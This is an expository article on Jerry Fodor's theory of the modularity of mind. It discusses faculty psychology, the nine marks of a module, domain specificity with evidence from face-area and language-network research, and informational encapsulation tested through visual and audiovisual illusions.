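# The modularity of mind: Fodor's theory, its assumptions and the challenge from cognitive variation

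## Fodor's theory and its background

The modularity of mind is the idea that the mind contains specialized systems, or modules, that work largely on their own. Most of the later debate starts from the version proposed by Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher who taught in MIT's philosophy and psychology departments. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argued that the systems for perception and language are modules, but the systems for reasoning and deciding are not. On this view, when a person looks at a scene or hears a sentence, the brain works out what is there without using most of what the person knows or wants. When the person thinks about the scene afterwards, however, anything they know might be relevant.

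Fodor summarized the theory in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries by other researchers. Evolutionary psychologists later extended the idea to the whole mind (*Modularity of Mind*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Psychologists also applied it to autism and to language disorders, where a child may have much more trouble with one ability than with others. Some of what people now associate with modularity comes from these applications rather than from Fodor.

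### Faculty psychology

Fodor presented his theory as a revival of faculty psychology, the old view that the mind consists of several fundamentally different mechanisms, or faculties. Faculty psychologists hold that most behavior comes from several faculties working at once. A researcher should therefore study each faculty by itself and then how they interact, a strategy Fodor calls "divide and conquer."

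Lists of faculties have varied over the centuries. Aristotle began with nutrition, perception and mind, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and a typical list from the medieval period onwards might include perception, memory, will, judgment, intellect and imagination. The lists are short because a faculty is more than an ability. Most people can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and so on without end, but nobody supposes that each sum has its own mechanism. Two psychologists can agree about what people can do and still disagree about which mechanisms are responsible.

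There are two ways to divide the mind into such mechanisms. The first is into horizontal faculties, each of which performs one kind of operation on any subject matter. If judgment is a horizontal faculty, a person uses the same judgment to tell weight from mass in physics and a tort from a misdemeanor in law. *Whirring Away*, a review in the London Review of Books, applies this view to memory, so that remembering a number and remembering a dance step are one process with different contents. Plato compared memory to an aviary in which a person keeps every piece of knowledge as a bird. Fodor notes that this is a horizontal theory because all the birds live in the same cage.

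A vertical faculty deals with one subject and performs all the operations that subject needs. The idea goes back to Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology. Gall denied that there is a general faculty of memory or judgment. He held that a musician uses a single faculty for music to perceive the relations between tones, remember tunes and judge harmonies. In his view, memory for mathematics belonged to a different faculty and had little in common with memory for music except the name.

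Gall argued for this from the unevenness of people's talents. If one memory served every subject, he argued, a person who learned music easily ought to learn geometry just as easily. Fodor rejects the argument because the same faculty can do well in one task and badly in another, depending on what else the task requires. Strong chess players remember the positions of pieces better than they remember other things, but only when the arrangement makes sense in the game. Their understanding of chess explains this without a special memory for it. Fodor nevertheless keeps Gall's idea of a vertical faculty, which he describes as specific to a subject, genetically determined, tied to its own brain structures, and free of competition with other faculties for shared memory or attention. Because Gall's case against horizontal faculties fails, a mind could contain both kinds, as it does in Fodor's own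 theory.

Faculty psychology lost its standing during the nineteenth century. Gall had also believed that the size of a brain area shows how well developed a faculty is, and that the skull fits the brain closely enough to reveal that size. When scientists gave up phrenology, they gave up faculties along with it. Critics also complained that faculties explain nothing, because saying that people can reason because they have a faculty of reason only repeats the fact. Fodor thinks the rise of a rival theory, associationism, mattered more. Its supporters hoped to explain all of mental life by simple links between ideas that occur together in experience, which would make faculties unnecessary.

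### The computational view of mind

Computers gave psychologists an answer to the complaint about empty explanations. Psychologists could now specify a faculty's input, its output, and the steps between them. Fodor holds that mental processes are computations, which are operations that transform representations (internal states that stand for things) in a way that respects their meaning.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* illustrates this with a small inference. Someone believes that if John ran, then Mary swam. On learning that John ran, they conclude that Mary swam. On Fodor's account, these beliefs involve representations structured much like sentences, and a mechanical process produces the conclusion by responding to that structure alone. The process would run the same way for any other pair of statements joined by "if" and "then," yet it leads from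 true beliefs to true beliefs. The mathematician Alan Turing had shown how to build a machine that does this with symbols, and Fodor took this result to explain how a physical brain could be rational.

A faculty, in these terms, is one of the mechanisms that carry out the operations. Fodor distinguishes this from the "mental organs" of Noam Chomsky, the linguist who did most to bring innate faculties back into discussion. By a language faculty Chomsky meant mainly a body of inborn information about what human languages can be like, whereas Fodor uses "faculty" to mean machinery. He illustrates the difference with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat a list of about seven unrelated items after one hearing. This limit comes from the machinery, not from a rule people know that tells them to stop at seven. People could also have inborn information about grammar without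 having separate machinery for language, since they might use that information with the same general machinery they use for everything else.

The theory therefore rests on two assumptions. One is that mental processes are computations, which Fodor says he assumes "without argument." The other is that the mind divides into parts that researchers can describe separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this second assumption a core commitment of cognitive science as a whole. It carries some risk, because two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ inside, and researchers cannot tell from behavior alone which one a person has. The psychologist Daniel Robinson, commenting on Fodor, added that experiments which force people to process information in a modular fashion will yield a modular picture of the mind. He pointed out that associationists also had large amounts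 of supporting data. His concern is fair, and it is a reason to seek several unrelated kinds of evidence, such as illusions, timing and the effects of brain damage.

### Perception between reflex and thought

Behaviorists, who dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, hoped to treat perception as a set of trained responses to stimuli. Cognitive psychologists answered that the stimulus contains too little information for that. For example, an object appears to stay the same size as it moves away, although its image on the retina shrinks. They concluded that the perceiver must be adding something, and so perception must involve inference. Fodor agrees, but he thinks they then went too far.

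Fodor's opponents on this point belonged to the "New Look," a movement in psychology whose best-known representative was Jerome Bruner. They treated perception as continuous with thought and therefore open to influence from a person's expectations, beliefs and desires. Fodor replies that thought differs from reflexes in two separate ways, which the New Look failed to distinguish.

A reflex involves no inference, because the stimulus sets off the response directly. It also takes no account of what the person believes or wants. Fodor asks the reader to imagine an old friend who would never, under any circumstances, poke a finger in the reader's eye. The reader knows this and would stake a great deal on it. If the friend jabs a finger close enough and fast enough, the reader still blinks. A move in chess is unlike a blink on both counts. The player works it out, and the choice depends on what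 the player believes about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player is trying to win at all. (Fodor adds that he does not mind whether real reflexes fit this description. He wants an ideal type for comparison.)

In Fodor's view, perception resembles thought in that it draws inferences, and reflexes in that it uses only a limited stock of information. He suggests that the New Look missed this possibility by assuming that, because perceptual inferences need background information as premises, they can use anything the person knows. The poverty of the stimulus shows only that perception must use some background information, which could be part or all of what the person knows. Fodor thinks it uses only part, chiefly because visual illusions persist in people who know that they are illusions. He also sees a biological advantage in this arrangement, since "prejudiced and wishful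 seeing makes for dead animals."

### From sound to belief

Fodor accordingly divides the mind into three kinds of system: transducers, input systems and central systems. Their roles are easiest to see in an example, such as a friend saying "The train leaves at nine" to someone who has just read in the newspaper that the drivers are on strike.

The sound first reaches the transducers. These devices at the body's sensory surfaces, such as the cochlea in the ear and the retina in the eye, convert physical energy into a form the brain can compute with. They neither add nor remove information, so at this stage the friend's remark is only a pattern of sound.

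The input system for language operates next. It contains a grammar of English, including a list of English words. It uses this grammar and the sound pattern to work out the speech sounds, the words and the structure of the sentence, and it delivers a representation of what the friend said. The story about the strike plays no part in this, and the hearer notices none of the intermediate stages. The process is fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who repeat speech aloud while they listen to it lag about 250 milliseconds behind the speaker, roughly the length of one syllable.

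Central systems then settle what to believe and what to do. They take the strike into account, and may also consider the friend's reliability or the hearer's wish to be in town by noon. The hearer understands that the friend said the train leaves at nine, but does not believe that it will. The central systems pass their result to the systems that produce behavior, and the hearer calls a taxi.

Fodor groups language with the senses because both take a signal at the surface of the body and produce a hypothesis about its cause. In vision the cause is an arrangement of objects, and in speech it is a person who meant to utter a particular sentence.

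The boundary between input systems and thought is less clear than Fodor's scheme suggests. David Caplan of the Montreal Neurological Institute noted in a commentary that Fodor sometimes credits input systems with fixing what a person believes on the basis of perception, and at other times gives them outputs as primitive as an early visual sketch of a scene. Caplan took the intended answer to lie in between, at syntactic structure in the case of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the boundary higher, at the meaning of what the speaker said. Its location affects the force of an objection from Roger Schank and Larry Hunter, two computer scientists who also commented on the theory. They argued that nobody can make sense of an utterance without knowing something about its topic. This objection is serious if the language system has to deliver full meanings, but much weaker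 if it delivers only sentence structure.

### The nine marks of a module

Fodor describes modules by nine features. The examples below mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow range of inputs or questions | A system that analyzes only faces, or only the grammar of sentences |
| Mandatory operation | The system runs whenever its input arrives, whether or not the person wants it to | English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise |
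| Limited central access | The person is not aware of the system's intermediate steps | A listener grasps a remark but cannot report how the analysis went |
| Fast processing | The system finishes in about half a second or less | People matched pictures to a description with 96% accuracy when each picture appeared for 167 milliseconds |
| Informational encapsulation | While it processes an input, the system can use only that input and its own store of information | The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them |
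| Shallow outputs | The results are cheap to compute and fairly general | Vision may deliver the category "dog" or "chair," but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | The system has its own dedicated brain circuits | Area V4 of the visual cortex, a proposed site for color vision |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can disable the system and leave others largely intact | Prosopagnosia, a loss of the ability to recognize faces |
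| Characteristic pace of development | The system appears in a set order and on a typical schedule | Single words at about 12 months, two-word "telegraphic" speech at about 18 |

Fodor counts a system as modular if it has most of the features on this list "to some interesting extent," but he does not offer the list as a definition. Modularity therefore comes in degrees, and a system can lack a feature or two and still qualify. Philosophers call a concept of this kind a cluster concept.

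Some of these features matter more than others, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes encapsulation as more or less essential and says it helps explain several of the others. A system that uses little information can finish quickly and with little computation, and one that doesn't draw on a person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to. Two years after the book, Fodor called encapsulation an essential property of modules and said that they tend to have the other features. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts domain specificity next to encapsulation at the center of the concept. These differences affect what would count as evidence against the theory. A perceptual system that made free use of the person's beliefs would be a direct counterexample to Fodor's claims about perception, while one that was rather slow or spread over several brain areas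 would just be an atypical module.

The list also supports the claim that input systems form a natural kind, a class whose members have many scientifically interesting properties in common besides the ones that define it. Gold is a typical example. Chemists define it by its atomic number and then find that every pure sample also has the same melting point and density. Fodor defines input systems by their job, which is to present the world to thought. This definition does not include speed, brain circuits or patterns of breakdown, so the systems would form a natural kind if they turned out to share those features too. Whether they do is an empirical question. Some might prove fast but influenced by beliefs, and others encapsulated but slow to develop and scattered across the brain. Each would then still be worth studying, but there would be little point in having one word for all of them.

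### Innateness, shared design and breakdown

Fodor takes modules to be largely innate, meaning that they develop according to an inborn plan that experience triggers but does not create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the last of the nine marks as a statement of innateness, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists innateness as a separate feature. It seems better to separate innateness from the ninth mark, because children could reach the same milestones at similar ages by learning from similar surroundings. Encapsulation in an adult also does not show whether the system was innate or learned. Fodor allows that learning could in principle produce elaborate and specific brain structures, though he thinks it unlikely.

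Fodor also assumes that people share one mental design. Gall had inferred faculties from differences between people. If one person is good at mathematics and hopeless at metaphysics, and another is the reverse, he reasoned that there must be two faculties. Fodor argues instead that if vertical faculties are like instincts, they belong to the species, and researchers should look for them in abilities that vary little from person to person. It is then natural to imagine a population whose members are all alike in their genes and brains, and Fodor does so, setting individual differences aside. The psychometrician John Carroll, commenting on Fodor, found this disappointing, since research on mental tests had by then distinguished up to thirty or so abilities, some of which might correspond to modules. Fodor also had philosophical reasons for wanting a fixed human nature, which he set against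 relativism. The simplification is a reasonable way to begin, just as an anatomy textbook describes one heart, but it is a choice of method and isn't evidence that minds in fact vary little.

Fodor takes the aphasias and agnosias, which are losses of language and of recognition, as signs that the systems behind these abilities are separate. Drawing conclusions about normal minds from injured ones requires a further assumption, that the injury removed one part and left the others working much as before. Psychologists who extended this reasoning to children with developmental conditions also had to assume that the rest of the child's mind develops as it would have anyway, because a child who never acquires an ability hasn't lost part of a complete mind.

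## Domain specificity

The narrower a system's subject matter, the more domain-specific it is. Fodor measured this by "the range of questions for which a device provides answers" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A system that could only identify people by their faces would be highly domain-specific, while a general faculty of judgment, used for law and physics alike, would not be. Most of Fodor's candidates are narrower than a whole sense such as vision, dealing instead with color, visual shape, sentence structure, or the recognition of faces and voices.

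Researchers disagree about how much domain specificity matters to modularity. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, reports that the psychologist Max Coltheart would define a module simply as a domain-specific system, while the philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that all modules are domain-specific. They disagree partly because people measure domain specificity in different ways.

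### Questions, inputs and stored information

Carruthers measures domain specificity by the inputs that switch a system on. This often gives the same result as Fodor's measure, since a system that responds only to faces can answer only questions about faces. But the two measures can give different results, as Margolis and Laurence (2023) show with an example in *Making sense of domain specificity*. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that people have a mechanism for detecting cheaters, meaning people who take a benefit to which they aren't entitled. The benefit might be money, a place at a good school or the use of someone's car, and the reasons a person is or isn't entitled to it vary just as much. The mechanism is highly domain-specific by Fodor's measure because it answers one narrow question, but much less so by Carruthers's because many kinds of situation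 can switch it on. A system could also be more domain-specific by Carruthers's measure than by Fodor's. For example, a system that only human voices switch on might work out who is speaking, how old they are and whether they are angry.

Margolis and Laurence think a system can be domain-specific through its inputs, its internal processing or its outputs. Any one of these is enough, although typical cases have all three. Their example of a typical case is the language faculty that Chomsky proposed. It takes in words and sentences rather than sounds in general, and processes them using options that exist only in grammar, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object. It produces only grammars, so it could not learn the rules of chess or find the way through a maze.

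Margolis and Laurence use a generous standard for domain specificity. They accept that a mechanism using ordinary statistics, which could have learned about anything, is domain-specific if its position in the mind means that it only ever receives information about faces. A system might therefore process only faces without working in a way that is specific to them.

Domain specificity is also different from encapsulation, which limits the stored information that a system can use once it has an input. Suppose that a system identifies faces and does nothing else, but can consult anything the person knows, including the fact that a certain colleague is abroad this week. It is domain-specific without being encapsulated. Real face recognition may be somewhat like this. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, repeat an observation by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, that people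 who instantly recognize a colleague in the hallway at work may be slow to recognize the same colleague in a foreign airport. (The delay could also arise after the face system has finished, when the person tries to remember who this is.)

Conversely, a device can be encapsulated without being domain-specific. Suppose a device only applies modus ponens, the rule used in the earlier example of John and Mary, which infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P." It works on statements about any subject, so it isn't domain-specific. If it uses only the two statements it receives and nothing else the person believes, it is encapsulated.

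Barrett and Kurzban think domain specificity and encapsulation are less clearly distinct than these examples suggest. If a module is like a pipe, domain specificity concerns what can enter at one end, and encapsulation concerns what can get in along the way. But if a system draws on many sources throughout processing, all of them could count as inputs, and the distinction becomes ambiguous. This is a reasonable worry about reasoning, which often has no clear starting point. It is less serious for perception, where processing starts when light or sound arrives.

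### Specialized jobs and specialized knowledge

Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialization, the job that natural selection shaped a system to do, and argue on this basis that modules exist throughout the mind. However, a system can have a specific job without being limited to one subject. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that horizontal faculties such as imagination and judgment have different functions but work on any topic.

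Margolis and Laurence similarly distinguish the number of subjects a system deals with from the number of operations it can perform. The device for modus ponens performs one operation on every subject, a face recognition system performs one operation on one subject, and a general-purpose learning network performs many operations on many subjects. A system could also perform many operations on one subject, such as a mechanism that learns food concepts, remembers meals and reasons about food but can do nothing else. Margolis and Laurence think this is possible but can't see why any organism would have it. But Gall believed in something very close to it, a musical faculty that perceived, remembered and judged music. Their doubt therefore also applies to vertical faculties as Gall originally conceived them, though not to the narrower systems that Fodor proposed.

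Barrett and Kurzban, by contrast, count modus ponens as domain-specific because it accepts only statements in an "if–then" format. They define a domain as a set of inputs with certain formal properties, whatever the inputs mean, because in their view neural circuits respond only to form. But every mechanism needs its input in some format, so this definition makes every mechanism domain-specific. Barrett and Kurzban accept that no natural line separates domain-specific mechanisms from general ones. Fodor's theory, however, depends on distinguishing systems that apply across subjects from systems that don't, and Margolis and Laurence's usage preserves that distinction.

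Chomsky's modules raise a different problem, because on one common reading they are innate bodies of knowledge rather than mechanisms. On another reading, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they are abstract descriptions of what people can do, which do not specify the mechanisms involved. Fodor later argued that calling information domain-specific is pointless, since the information that cats scratch is trivially specific to cats. Margolis and Laurence reply that the claim becomes informative for larger bodies of knowledge, since one might be entirely about dangerous animals while another covers animals, tools, numbers and social norms. Innate knowledge of grammar would be domain-specific in this sense, but evidence for it would not show that children have a language module in Fodor's sense, because his modules are mechanisms.

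### What counts as a domain

All of these measures require a way to draw boundaries between domains, which Khalidi's *Domain Specificity* (2023) also identifies as a challenge for the concept. If a system's domain is whatever the system processes, every system is domain-specific and the claim is trivial. Fodor saw this problem and assumed that researchers can identify domains independently of the systems that deal with them. He wrote that if one mechanism helps a person both to identify wildflowers and to balance a checkbook, there is good reason to think that it crosses domains. That judgment relies on already knowing that flowers and checkbooks are different subjects.

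Margolis and Laurence hold that a domain is a subject matter as a mind represents it, not simply a collection of things. A system for representing creatures with hearts therefore has a different domain from one for representing creatures with kidneys, even if every creature with a heart also has kidneys. Domains also don't have to match scientific categories. Biologists don't recognize trees as a single natural group, but a system for everyday thinking about living things might treat them as one. Cows, shoelaces, exoplanets and musical instruments do not form a domain, because human minds do not treat them as one kind of thing.

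This brings back some of the circularity that Fodor wanted to avoid, since facts about the mind now determine what the domains are. Margolis and Laurence answer the charge of triviality by pointing out that a system can still fail to be domain-specific if it deals with many unrelated subjects and treats them as different. A researcher can also guard against triviality by describing the proposed domain before finding out what the system responds to.

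Faces meet this standard well. A researcher can define a face, show people faces and other objects, and test whether the supposed face system responds to both. "Speech" is less clear, because it could mean the sounds of the human voice or the sentences people express with them. Sign languages have grammar without sound, so a system for analyzing voices and a system for analyzing sentences would have different domains. Anyone proposing a speech module needs to specify which domain it covers.

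Margolis and Laurence count chess and shaking hands as domains because they see no reason to exclude a subject for being narrow, unimportant or learned through long practice. But they add that whether an expert has a mechanism specific to the subject is a separate empirical question. For example, if Fodor is right about strong chess players' memory for positions, their knowledge is specific to chess but the memory system that uses it isn't.

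### Faces and the expertise hypothesis

Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, looked for a part of the brain specific to faces. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of 15 people they found a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects. In further tests on groups of five people, the patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. It also responded more to faces than to hands, which suggests that it was not reacting to body parts in general.

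Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed that the face area might instead deal with any category whose members look alike and which the person has learned to tell apart. Nearly everyone is an expert at telling faces apart, but few people are as good with houses or hands. In *Expertise for cars and birds recruits brain areas involved in face recognition* (2000), they scanned car and bird experts looking at faces, cars, birds and familiar objects. The face area in the right hemisphere responded more strongly to the category in which a person was an expert. Within each group, scores on a separate test of expertise predicted how strongly the area responded to birds compared with cars.

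One possible defense of a face module uses Sperber's distinction between a system's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to process, and its actual domain, all the inputs that trigger it. Barrett and Kurzban point out that a face system will probably respond to other things that share the formal properties of faces. The front of a car might be an example. But this can't explain the result by itself, because the difference depended on who was looking, and a car looks no more like a face to a car expert than to a bird expert.

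Attention is a better alternative explanation, since experts may look harder at things that interest them. Assaf Harel and colleagues (2010), in *Top-down engagement modulates the neural expressions of visual expertise*, found that car experts had extra activity across much of the visual cortex and beyond when they looked at cars. When the task made the cars irrelevant, most of this activity disappeared and the experts' responses became similar to novices'. This suggests at least part of the effect comes from interest in cars rather than from a system that processes them automatically.

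Another concern was that ordinary fMRI blurs neighboring patches of brain. In *A cortical region consisting entirely of face-selective cells*, Doris Tsao and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by recording from single cells in macaque monkeys. In one face area, 97% of the cells that responded to images were strongly selective for faces. However, these monkeys were not experts on cars or birds, so the study doesn't rule out Gauthier's hypothesis. In *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity in the fusiform face area*, Rankin McGugin and colleagues (2012) scanned people at high resolution. The response to cars rose with expertise in a region of about 200 square millimeters in the right hemisphere, centered on the point where the response to faces was strongest, so blurring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

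Scans can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested this more directly in a patient with electrodes on the surface of the brain. When they stimulated sites that responded selectively to faces, the patient saw parts of faces on whatever was in view, including a box and a ball. The evidence comes from one person, but it is hard to explain if the area only helps to tell similar objects apart. The most plausible reading of these studies together is that the area has a strong preference for faces and can also take part in other kinds of expert recognition.

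Whether responding to other objects makes the face area less domain-specific depends on how it represents them. Margolis and Laurence measure domain specificity by the number of domains a system treats as distinct, regardless of their size, so a system for tools is no more specific than one for physical objects in general. If the face area treats faces, cars and birds alike, as similar things to tell apart, it has one broad domain and is fully domain-specific, but if it treats them as different subjects, it has several domains and is less domain-specific. The strength of its response in a scanner doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

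### Neural reuse

The dispute about the face area is part of a larger argument over whether modules have their own brain tissue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system strongly localized if its circuits occupy a fairly limited part of the brain and serve that system alone. The circuits need not all be in one place. Butterfill notes that face detection appears to involve at least three regions with related specialties.

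The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that few systems meet the second condition. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, language, emotion, reasoning and the control of action. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Anderson concludes that the brain regularly puts existing circuits to new uses while they keep their old ones. If modules require dedicated circuits, this reuse implies that there are few modules.

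The philosopher John Zerilli applies this argument to language in *The Adaptable Mind*. Pan and Li (2022) summarize his case in *Book review of the adaptable mind*. Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, is also active in tasks involving action. Because language appeared late in human evolution, Zerilli thinks it more likely adapted existing circuits than evolved new ones. He also does not think that a unique pattern of connections between shared regions would make language a module, because these connections seem to vary from one occasion to the next. He thinks that brain regions have fairly stable capacities, which many functions use in different combinations, and he does not conclude that the brain can reorganize itself without limit.

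Defenders of modules can reply that Fodor identifies a system by what it does. He wrote that describing a memory system by its operations leaves open whether it has its own areas of the brain. Two programs can run on the same computer chip without either having access to the other's data, and two mental processes could likewise share circuits while each remains encapsulated. This reply succeeds against the claim that reuse makes modules impossible, but it gives up dedicated circuits, which are one of the nine marks of a module and help to explain another, selective breakdowns. If two systems share a circuit, damage to it should usually affect both.

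Another reply is that the circuits may not be shared. Zerilli himself allows for what he calls neural redundancy, in which neighboring patches of cortex have similar structures and the brain contains several copies of one type of circuit. Language and action might then use different copies. Large reviews such as Anderson's can't easily detect this, because they count two tasks as using the same region even if the tasks activate different parts of it.

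### The language network

Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher addressed this problem in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011). Most earlier researchers had averaged the scans of many people. Because the position of language areas varies from person to person, one person's language area can line up with another person's area for something else, and the average will show an overlap that no individual brain has. Fedorenko and her colleagues located the language areas separately in each person, by finding where the brain responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They then measured how these areas responded to arithmetic, working memory, music and tasks that require controlling attention, and found little or no response to any of them.

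The same approach helps explain the findings about Broca's area. In *Language-selective and domain-general regions lie side by side within Broca's area* (2012), Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher found that it contains at least two kinds of tissue. One responds to language and hardly at all to other tasks. Another, next to it, responds to many kinds of difficult task, so a study that treats Broca's area as one region will find that it responds both to language and to difficult tasks of many kinds.

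Computer code provides a harder test, because programming languages have their own words and grammar. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2020) asked programmers to read short programs and work out their output. The language areas responded strongly when the same problems were written as ordinary sentences, but weakly or not at all to the code. This suggests that the domain of these areas is human language rather than structured symbols in general.

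These results count against the claim that language has no brain tissue dedicated to it, at least in typical adults. They don't show that the tissue was specific to language from birth, since a system might become specialized through use. They also concern a network of several areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, which could contain several modules or none. Pan and Li similarly object that Zerilli concentrates on Broca's area when language depends on much larger networks. If they are right, activity in Broca's area during other tasks is weak evidence about whether the rest of the language system is domain-specific.

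## Informational encapsulation

Brain tissue that responds only to language could still belong to a system that draws on everything a person believes, so this kind of specialization does not show that a system is encapsulated. Much of the experimental debate over Fodor's theory of perception concerns whether vision and hearing are encapsulated.

### Fodor's two conditions

Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database and sets two conditions for encapsulation. First, the module can use only the information in that database and current sensory stimulation. Second, the module must lack access to at least some information that is available to some process of thought. Without the second condition, a system whose database held everything the person knows would count as encapsulated.

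The limits must also be fairly permanent and come from the way the mind is built. Someone who forgets about a strike while planning a train journey has failed to use something they know, but this doesn't make planning encapsulated, because a reminder would correct the mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that information a system looks up while working does not count as its input. Otherwise, every system would be encapsulated, since anything it consulted would be input by definition.

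Neither condition limits the size of the database or specifies how information gets into it. An adult who learns Italian presumably adds Italian words to the language system's database. This makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible, because a defender can explain an awkward result by proposing that the information was already in the database. The second condition is also weak, since a single unavailable fact would satisfy it. In his book, Fodor made the stronger claim that perception generally uses "considerably less than the organism may know."

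Encapsulation is stricter than cognitive impenetrability, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. A system is cognitively impenetrable if the content of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions does not directly influence it. All encapsulated systems are impenetrable, but a system for hearing speech could be impenetrable without being encapsulated if it used information from vision but none of the person's beliefs.

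The words "directly" and "content" exclude some uninteresting cases. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016) point out in *Cognition does not affect perception* that people who want darkness can close their eyes. Their desire changes what they see, but only by changing the input. Fear widens the eyes and so alters the light that reaches the retina. If worry about an exam gives someone a headache that blurs their vision, the blur is unrelated to the worry's content.

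Encapsulation also differs from limited central access, which concerns information leaving a system rather than entering it. Even if a listener is unaware of the intermediate steps in understanding a sentence, those steps might still have drawn on any amount of background knowledge.

### The argument from illusions

The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length. One has ordinary arrowheads at its ends, and the other has fins that open outward, away from the line. The line with the outward fins looks longer. Fodor's argument runs as follows:

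1. A person who has measured the lines knows that they are equal.
2. The lines still look unequal to that person.
3. If the visual system could use this knowledge, the lines would look equal.
4. Therefore the visual system cannot use something that is available to thought.

Fodor makes the same argument about desires, since even badly wanting the illusion to disappear doesn't remove it. No one disputed the first two premises. Bruner had discussed the same illusion, along with the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular even to people who know its true shape. He thought such cases should not distract from the role of inference in both perception and thought.

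The third premise is much less secure, because the visual system might have access to the belief but give more weight to other evidence. Suppose the system starts from the person's belief and sets the odds at 100 to 1 that the lines are equal, but the fins and other cues favor unequal lines by 10,000 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines these figures into odds of 100 to 1 that the lines are unequal. The lines would still look unequal even though the system had used the belief.

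When the same person thinks about the lines, they easily trust the measurement over the appearance. If vision had the same information and gave it the same weight, the measurement should override the appearance there too. This alternative therefore requires vision to give beliefs less weight than thought does, which already limits their influence, though less strictly than Fodor's theory does. If apparent length is a compromise between the belief and the cues, the alternative also suggests that learning the truth should weaken the illusion somewhat. Because the illusion's persistence alone fits both accounts, researchers would need to measure its size before and after people learn the truth to tell the accounts apart.

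Caplan suggested in his commentary on Fodor that, alternatively, perhaps nothing keeps a person's general knowledge out of the language system, but hardly any of it is relevant to working out the structure of a sentence. The system would then look encapsulated without having any barrier. This is plausible for grammar, but it doesn't work for the Müller-Lyer figure, where the belief that the lines are equal is highly relevant.

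The illusions therefore support a modest conclusion, that some beliefs fail to correct some appearances. Fodor's own summary of what they show about how much of our knowledge affects the way we see is "at most, less than all of it." Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, notes that even after describing the illusions in his book, Fodor wrote that he had so far given only "impressionistic" arguments. (People in different cultures also differ in how strongly they see the illusion, but this concerns the effects of long experience rather than of a current belief.)

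### Conditions for a counterexample

By the 1980s psychologists had reported many effects of knowledge on perception. Fodor answered that an experiment must meet three conditions before it counts against encapsulation.

Evidence against encapsulation must show that a module uses information from outside its own database. Showing that people hear words more easily than nonsense syllables is not enough, since a language module would contain a list of words.

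The effect must also occur during perception, not afterwards. People may take longer over an implausible sentence because they can't believe that the speaker said it, even though they heard it clearly. Fodor also excludes a "criterion shift," in which a person hears the same thing as before but becomes more willing to give a certain answer.

Finally, the experiment must test the system that normally performs the task. If a recording is so noisy that the language module fails, listeners may guess, and their guesses will reflect what they know.

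The second condition is hard to object to but difficult to apply. The third has a drawback. If beliefs are available to vision but usually outweighed, they should make the most difference when the input is poor, and Fodor allows the defender to set those cases aside. People also spend much of their lives looking at things in dim light and listening to speech in noisy rooms. It seems fair to exclude a stimulus that people consciously puzzle over, but less fair to exclude one they perceive without noticing anything wrong.

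Fodor thought very few experiments met all three conditions, though he accepted that better ones might prove him wrong. Three decades later, Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thought, emotion or action on vision, and argued that none was convincing. They shared Fodor's concern about judgment and added that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, that the images may differ in simple features such as brightness, and that an effect may come from attention or memory.

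### Seeing with sound

The McGurk effect looks like a failure of encapsulation but may not be one. People who watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da," so vision evidently influences hearing. However, the mouth movements may be part of the normal input to a speech system that uses both eyes and ears. If so, the system uses no information beyond its own input, and the effect does not meet Fodor's first condition for a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this defense.

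This defense is harder to apply to the double flash illusion, in which people report seeing two flashes when a single flash accompanies two beeps. Lip movements are relevant to a speech system, but there is no obvious specialized system whose subject includes both flashes and beeps. Firestone and Scholl describe a similar case, in which two moving discs meet on a screen and appear either to pass through each other or to rebound. If a beep sounds as they overlap, people see them bounce.

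Firestone and Scholl reply that the whole process could take place within perception. The beeps change what people see in less than 100 milliseconds, whether or not the person wants them to. This is a good defense of cognitive impenetrability, because no belief or desire is involved. But it doesn't show that vision by itself is encapsulated, since information from hearing affects what people see.

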